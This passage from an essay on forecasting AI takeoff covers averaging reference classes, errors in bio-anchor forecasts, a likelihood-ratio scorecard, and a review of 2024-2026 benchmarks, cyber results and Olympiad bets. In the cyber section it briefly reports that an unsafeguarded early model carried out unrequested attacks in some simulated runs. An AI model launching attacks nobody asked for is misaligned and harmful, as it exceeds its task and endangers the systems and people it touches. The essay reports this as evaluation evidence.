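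The mistake was in an input that every anchor shared, the yearly gain in computing efficiency from better methods. Cotra expected about 30%, but the actual gain was about 200%. There were also smaller errors in the same direction, and the effective computing power available for training grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. GPT-3 used about 10^23 operations. Going from there to 10^35 takes nearly 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and less than 12 at 10.7-fold growth. Moving the target by a factor of ten changes the date by less than two years, even at the slower rate.

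Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model. Her weights spanned thirteen orders of magnitude, which made the forecast look cautious, but they accounted only for uncertainty about the target and not for uncertainty about how quickly AI would approach it, which mattered more.

### The case for mixing

No single reference class fits AI well, so a forecaster who relies on one will sound too sure. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky complained that forecasts from a single reference class are often more specific than anyone's knowledge justifies. His example was the claim that the economy will double in size every month to every year, depending on the estimate, in the next great phase of growth. Using several classes widens the range of forecasts, which usually reflects the uncertainty better.

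Muehlhauser adds that people combine perspectives all the time. Someone choosing a restaurant in a strange city looks at reviews, asks a friend and remembers which cuisines they like. The best political forecasters in Philip Tetlock's 2005 study also tended to combine many perspectives. This is decent evidence for combining perspectives, but not for giving them any particular weights.

Muehlhauser would also adjust the mixture when he knows of a mechanism that it leaves out. If he had just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, he would change his forecast of dinner, regardless of the reviews. His more serious example is the speed of individual computer processors, which rose for decades and stalled around 2004 because of heat. Extrapolating the trend would not have predicted the stall, but someone who understood the physics could have.

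A reader asked whether anyone had predicted it, and a researcher replied in the comments that the chip industry's own planning documents contained a warning that progress might hit a wall between 2003 and 2005. Yet the same series of documents kept including targets for processor speed that turned out to be far too high. The engineers knew the mechanism and still didn't know how much to adjust, which is a good reason to make such adjustments modest when the mechanism is as poorly understood as AI takeoff.

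### Objections and replies

It's easy to choose weights that give the answer you want. If the forecast from evolution is 60% and the other is 5%, giving evolution a weight of 9% makes the weighted average 10%, and a weight of 64% makes it 40%. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn changed Cotra's weights, reducing the weight on the evolution anchor to between 3% and 5%, and got dates from about 2032 to 2041. He also changed other inputs, so the weights don't explain the whole difference from Cotra's dates.

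Picking a single comparison doesn't avoid this problem, because it gives one class a weight of 100%. Published weights at least show where two people disagree. Davidson's report came with an online tool where readers could enter their own weights. A forecaster can also work out which weights would change a decision. If a government would take the same precautions at 10% as at 40%, there is no need to argue about the weights.

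The forecasts in the mixture may be a bigger problem than the weights. We can't derive a percentage from human evolution, so the 60% is a guess. Halving it to 30% lowers the straight average from 21.5% to 12.5%.

Classes can also share evidence. Cumulative culture and human evolution are two explanations of the same event, the rise of humans. Suppose a forecaster gives evolution and technology equal weight and gets an average of 32.5%. Adding culture as a third equal class, which like evolution gives 60%, raises the average to 41.7%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new. The remedy is to give weight to the rise of humans as a whole and then divide it between the two explanations. Cotra's anchors similarly shared an input, and the only remedy there was to examine that input.

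An average may also describe an outcome that can't happen. If takeoff is equally likely to last two months or twenty years, the average is about ten years, and a plan for ten years suits neither case. This is a strong objection to averaging durations but a weaker one to averaging probabilities. A 21.5% chance of a jump is a sensible number to bet on, even though a jump will either happen or not. The forecaster should report both outcomes with their probabilities and let people plan for each.

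The last objection is about language. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo lists things he has heard people call "the outside view", a term that originally meant forecasting from a reference class. His list includes extending a trend, trusting experts and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. Cotra's model is on both this list and his list of things people call "the inside view", which means reasoning from how something works. He guesses that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involve reference classes, and he worries that the other methods get undeserved credibility from the name.

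Yudkowsky suggested in reply that a forecaster is drawing an analogy, not using a reference class, if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another. By that standard, both comparisons for AI are probably analogies. An AI that does its own research differs from bridges and ships more than they differ from each other, and human evolution has no second case to compare it with.

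Kokotajlo proposed that people stop using the phrase "outside view" altogether. A later reviewer thought this went too far, because a concept can be useful even when people misuse it, and suggested that people say what they mean when they use the phrase. Kokotajlo agreed that this was sensible but stood by his stronger version. Muehlhauser had already proposed a smaller change, saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that someone chose it. For takeoff, the reviewer's advice seems enough if people also name the reference class and how many cases it contains. Otherwise, a 5% estimate based on "technology" can sound authoritative without specifying which technologies were counted.

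### When mixing is defensible

A mixture of comparisons is worth using if it meets these conditions:

1. Every comparison forecasts the same event. A jump in test scores and a jump in economic output don't belong in one average.
2. The forecaster sets the weights before seeing the result, and says what evidence would change them.
3. Each past event counts once, however many classes it appears in.
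4. The forecaster tests the inputs that all the classes share as carefully as the weights.
5. The forecaster reports how the answer changes with other reasonable weights and with the other averaging rule.

When someone understands how the parts of AI development fit together, dividing the question between the comparisons or switching from one to the other is better than averaging them, because other people can check each number separately. Averaging is the fallback when nobody knows which comparison applies.

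Forecasters also have to avoid counting the criteria twice. They can start with a mixture, such as the 21.5% in the example, and adjust it with likelihood ratios for the target, competition and the other criteria. Or they can use those criteria to set the weights on evolution and technology. If they do both, a fact such as the long-standing target of AI development lowers the estimated chance of a jump twice, through the weights and through the likelihood ratio.

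## A worked judgement of frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

The numbers in this example illustrate the procedure. They aren't a forecast, because most of the inputs are rough judgements. The question is whether a single AI system will arrive at least ten years ahead of trend on a broad measure of ability while people or the chips they buy still limit the pace of research. The calculation starts with even odds between a jump, as in human evolution, and steady progress, as in most technology.

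### The scorecard

In this table, "3 for steady" means a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of steady progress. The last row comes from the comparison with cumulative culture.

| Criterion | Central ratio | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 for steady | 1 to 5 for steady | Developers have selected for usefulness for years, but for the harder parts of AI research only recently |
| Competition | 1.5 for steady | 1 to 2 for steady | Several developers are close together and copy one another, though busy fields have jumped too |
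| Feedback | 1 | 1.25 for either side | Fast rounds make progress steep, which is different from making it smooth |
| Intermediate versions | 1.5 for steady | 1 to 2 for steady | Customers already pay for systems that do part of a job |
| Recursive improvement | 1 | 1 to 3 for a jump | The loop is probably not yet self-sustaining, but the estimates are loose |
| Learning lost after use | 1.5 for a jump | 1 to 3 for a jump | AI agents forget most of what they work out, so an overhang could build up |

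Multiplying the ratios for steady progress and dividing by the one for a jump gives:

3 × 1.5 × 1 × 1.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5 = 4.5

The odds are therefore 4.5 to 1 in favour of steady progress, and the chance of a jump is 1 ÷ 5.5, or 18%.

The same ratios gave about 5% earlier because that calculation started from a 20% chance instead of 50%. Starting from the lowest and highest survey figures, 8% and 32%, would give 2% and 9%. The starting odds therefore matter about as much as any single criterion. Even odds are hard to defend as a belief about technology, but they make each criterion's effect easier to see.

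### Counting shared evidence once

Three of the six rows favour steady progress, and all three depend partly on many customers being willing to pay for a slightly better AI. Their spending shows developers what to select for, attracts rivals and makes weaker versions worth selling. A forecaster who treats these rows as a single piece of evidence would keep only the largest ratio, 3. The odds of steady progress then fall to 3 ÷ 1.5, or 2 to 1, and the chance of a jump rises to 33%.

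That correction is probably too large, since copying between rivals smooths progress in a way that a clear target doesn't. The central values therefore support a figure between 18% and 33%.

A sceptic about jumps could take the end of each range that most favours steady progress, and a believer the other end:

| Values used | Odds | Chance of a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 4.5 to 1 for steady | 18% |
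| Central, shared evidence counted once | 2 to 1 for steady | 33% |
| Sceptic's | 25 to 1 for steady | 4% |
| Sceptic's, shared evidence counted once | 6.25 to 1 for steady | 14% |
| Believer's | 11 to 1 for a jump | 92% |

Two people can agree on every fact in the scorecard and still get 4% and 92%. Changing one row at a time, with the others at their central values, shows where the disagreement comes from:

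| Criterion changed | With the sceptic's value | With the believer's value |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 12% | 40% |
| Recursive improvement | 18% | 40% |
| Learning lost after use | 13% | 31% |
| Competition | 14% | 25% |
| Intermediate versions | 14% | 25% |
| Feedback | 15% | 22% |

The result is most sensitive to the target, followed by recursive improvement. Both depend heavily on the ability to do AI research. The central ratio for the target is about right if developers have been training and testing for all of that ability for years, but the ratio is closer to 1 if they have neglected the parts that are hard to grade. With the believer's values in both rows, the chance of a jump rises to 67%.

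There is some reason to take the believer's value for recursive improvement seriously. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### The record so far

None of the main measures of AI ability from 2024 to 2026 contains a ten-year jump. One measure of its effects might.

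| Measure | Step | Ahead of the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 167 to 174, September to November 2026 | About 3 months |
| METR's time horizon | 320 minutes to about 12 hours, November 2025 to February 2026 | 5 to 8 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 30% to 63%, July to September 2026 | About 3 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% to 98%, July 2025 to September 2026 | Unclear, because the problems changed |
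| Serious software flaws disclosed in a month | More than 3.5 times the old record, June 2026 | Perhaps 7 to 13 years |

### Epoch's index

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. It advises caution about scores from before 2023. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, above the trend before Astra. Zvi, in *AI #195*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since matched it.

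At 15 points a year, Fable's seven-point gain over Astra would take 0.47 years. Fable came out about ten weeks after Astra, so it arrived roughly three months early. Even that estimate is uncertain, because Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier Google model, a score of 154 with a range of 151.5 to 158.4, which is about as wide as Fable's lead over Astra.

The change in 2024 was larger, but it was an increase in the index's rate of growth. By November 2026 the index was about 18 points higher than it would have been at the old rate of 8 points a year. That difference equals a little over two years of progress at that rate, and it built up over dozens of releases.

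Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to part of the data, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and tested how well each predicted the next six months. On three of four measures, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for earlier models. The reasoning models had a one-off advantage and then improved two to three times as fast as the earlier ones. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the study couldn't settle on a growth rate.

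Grace noticed a similar pattern in older technologies, where a jump often came with a faster trend. But the jump was small by the standard used here. Ten years of progress at the old rate would be 80 points, and the index has gained only 48 since GPT-4.

The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on training for those conditions. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train for them. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so this measure could have missed a change.

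An index also lacks a natural unit. Its scale comes from a statistical model of which tests are harder, much as an IQ scale does, so a ten-point gain near the bottom may not be the same improvement as a ten-point gain near the top. A different scale could turn a steady line into a curve, though it would be hard to make this record show a ten-year jump.

### METR's time horizon

The time horizon of the best AI systems doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Moving the starting year from 2023 to 2024 raises the apparent speed by about half, with no change in the models. Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly around four months.

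Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in that table. Less than three months later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, five or six months earlier than the trend of doubling every seven months would predict. METR later corrected its method, which lowered some recent figures by up to 20%. If the full correction applies to Opus 4.5 but not to Opus 4.6, then Opus 4.6 was about eight months early.

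A ten-year jump on the same trend would be about 17 doublings. Starting from 320 minutes, the resulting system could complete tasks requiring more than 300 years of full-time human work. Probably only a finished takeoff would qualify, so we learn very little from a record without such a jump.

### Faster progress at one company

The acceleration inside Anthropic is steep, but a company that improves 1.9 times as fast for a year ends the year only 0.9 years ahead of its old trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations.

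The public figures depend on method too. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies' models. Infobae reports that METR also raised a third possibility, that progress was unusually slow during its baseline years.

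A similar problem affects revenue, which is closer to the economic growth that Christiano wanted to measure. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eight-fold in early 2026. Anthropic's rising share of the total could explain at least part of this apparent acceleration, because Anthropic had been growing ten-fold a year and OpenAI three- to four-fold.

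Suppose one company earns $100 million and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $10 million and grows ten-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. A forecaster who saw only the total might mistake this for the start of a takeoff.

### When the test or the set-up changes

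ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that AI systems have to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. The best AI score was about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published in September, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own methods for managing what information stays available to the model.

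The score rose by about 7.4 points a month from March to July. Compared with that trend, 62.7% came about three months early and 99.9% about eight months early. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison with other models. However, two earlier scores are a poor basis for a trend, and a line that starts near zero is weak evidence of the normal rate of progress.

The same model scored 37 points higher on the same day with a different harness because that harness gave it better ways to handle its own records. This is also mild evidence for the last row of the scorecard, since it shows that a model can have abilities that the surrounding software doesn't use. But other developers can copy good record-keeping, and the gain depended on a test where memory matters a great deal.

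FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard, research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the set in June 2026 with a corrected version that has 43 Tier 4 problems. Astra scored 97.6% on those in September, and an AI soon solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

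Wrong answers in the original set would have made earlier models look worse than they were, so the rise was probably somewhat less steep than the two scores suggest. Percentages also make progress look faster in the middle of a rise. If the odds of solving a typical problem grew by the same factor each month, taking the score from 5% to 97.6% over 14 months, the score would go from 20% to 80% in less than six of those months. A test on which scores are close to 100% also has the same ceiling problem as METR's tasks.

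### Cyber ability and its effects

Results on the British AI Security Institute's tests of cyber ability were above trend by May 2026, but that doesn't make them a discontinuity. At a doubling time of four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a billion-fold improvement, which no hacking test could measure. In September the institute reported that an early version of Astra, without OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse, carried out an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. The difference is worrying, but it mixes what a model can do with what it tends to do, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

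The effects outside the laboratory were more abrupt. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. If the record had been growing by 20% a year, this was nearly seven years ahead of trend, and at 10% a year, about 13 years ahead. Both growth rates are illustrative. The June figure partly reflects who had access to the model and when they chose to publish, and the monthly count may fall once organisations have worked through their old code.

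This is still the closest the record comes to a discontinuity. The AI's ability to find flaws had been rising for some time, but the resulting disclosures by organisations jumped all at once. Before the spring, a forecaster would have had little warning from disclosures alone, but some from the tests.

The advantage didn't stay with one company for long. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from fixes that hadn't yet reached users.

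Some recent results can't be scored in years. Zvi says in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic then cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A newsletter isn't enough to establish a claim of this size. Even if the proof holds up, AI systems had no earlier rate of proving the Riemann Hypothesis, so the formula can't be applied. A forecaster could instead count difficult conjectures solved per year, but would have to choose the list before seeing which ones had been solved.

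### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree on one question that could be settled within a few years, which was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. The Olympiad is a yearly contest of six very hard problems for school students, and about 8% of contestants win gold. In Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at under 8%, and the chance of one solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth, at under 4%. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at more than 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

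*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's systems solved four problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 points, a silver-medal score. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed two to three days of computation. In 2025 an advanced Gemini model read the problems in English and solved five of the six within the contest's time limit. The Olympiad's coordinators graded its answers and awarded 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal score.

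OpenAI also claimed a gold-medal score. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes an OpenAI researcher who says the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet. His *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* reports that both companies' systems scored 35 and failed on problem six. So AI reached a gold-medal score, which Christiano had given less than an 8% chance, but neither system solved the hardest problem, which he had given less than 4%. The original challenge also required the developer to publish the system before the contest, but Yudkowsky had forecast only the technical ability. A commenter on Christiano's post reports that a prediction market on the question resolved to yes and that Christiano confirmed it.

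Yudkowsky gave the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did, so the likelihood ratio in his favour is 2. If no AI had won gold, the ratio in Christiano's favour would have been only 1.1 (92% ÷ 84%). Before the result was known, one reader objected that even the factor of 2 was too generous, since neither man had spent much time on the question.

Christiano had also said that a gold medal would raise his own chance of a "hard takeoff" from 30% to 50%. That multiplies the odds by about 2.3, and the same change in the scorecard would raise the chance of a jump from 18% to 34%. He thought a gold medal would suggest that engineering effort limits progress more than the gradual growth of models does.

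But the same post gives good reasons for a smaller change. Little money had gone into AI for proving theorems, so his rule about smooth progress in crowded fields hardly applied. There was also almost no trend to extrapolate, and he described the forecast as mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. The outcome showed that AI mathematics improved faster than he expected, but not that it jumped. By the time of the 2025 contest, Epoch AI already considered the baseline high and warned that some results could cause excitement without revealing much new about AI's mathematical ability. A ratio of about 1.2 seems enough, and it would raise the 18% to 21%.

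### Why the record separates the two views only weakly

The Olympiad was an odd question to choose, since it has little to do with takeoff. Christiano and Yudkowsky chose it because they could hardly find anything else to disagree about before the end. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano expects steady growth and Yudkowsky expects steady growth until we suddenly die, and "these worlds look the same until you are dead."

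Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was, such as the world economy doubling within four years or someone spending $10 trillion to train one model. Nobody could have known by 2026 whether these would happen. Christiano was willing to bet on economic growth, but he pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win until just before the end of the world, when the winnings would be of little use.

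A smooth record adds little to the scorecard. If AI progresses steadily, the chance of seeing no ten-year jump from 2024 to 2026 might be 99%. On the other view, the jump probably comes later, after AI takes over AI research, so the chance of seeing none in those years might be 95%. The ratio is 1.04, which barely changes the 18%. The forecaster should also hesitate to use this ratio at all, because the ratio for intermediate versions already rests on much of the same evidence.

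Even an AI takeoff that closely followed human evolution might not show up as a discontinuity. Astral Codex Ten points out that the human share of evolutionary history since the Cambrian corresponds to about one year of AI's history since 1955. At Anthropic's recent pace of releases, that year would include at least one intermediate version and possibly six. Observers might see a year of extremely steep progress in which no single release was ten years ahead of trend. It would still count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's economic test, because world output would hardly have time to respond.

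The same essay recounts a dispute about perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In the comments on the original debate, Matthew Barnett showed that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could tell in advance from a perplexity score that a model would be useful at that level and useless at a slightly worse one. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that after a disaster people could find smooth trends that had not helped predict it. Christiano answered that he was equally happy to forecast gradual change in jobs and revenue, and asked Yudkowsky to propose a better measure if he didn't like those.

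Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to help pace AI development. A regulator could use this figure to detect a sudden change in the rate of improvement in pretraining. But they couldn't tell from it which value marks the point where AI can run its own research, just as they couldn't have told from perplexity when GPT-3 would be able to do arithmetic.

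An actual jump would be much stronger evidence than its absence. With the same illustrative numbers, a ten-year jump within two or three years has a 1% chance if progress is steady and a 5% chance if it isn't. A jump would therefore multiply the odds of the jump view by five, raising its probability from 18% to 53%, whereas another year or two without one would lower it by less than a percentage point.
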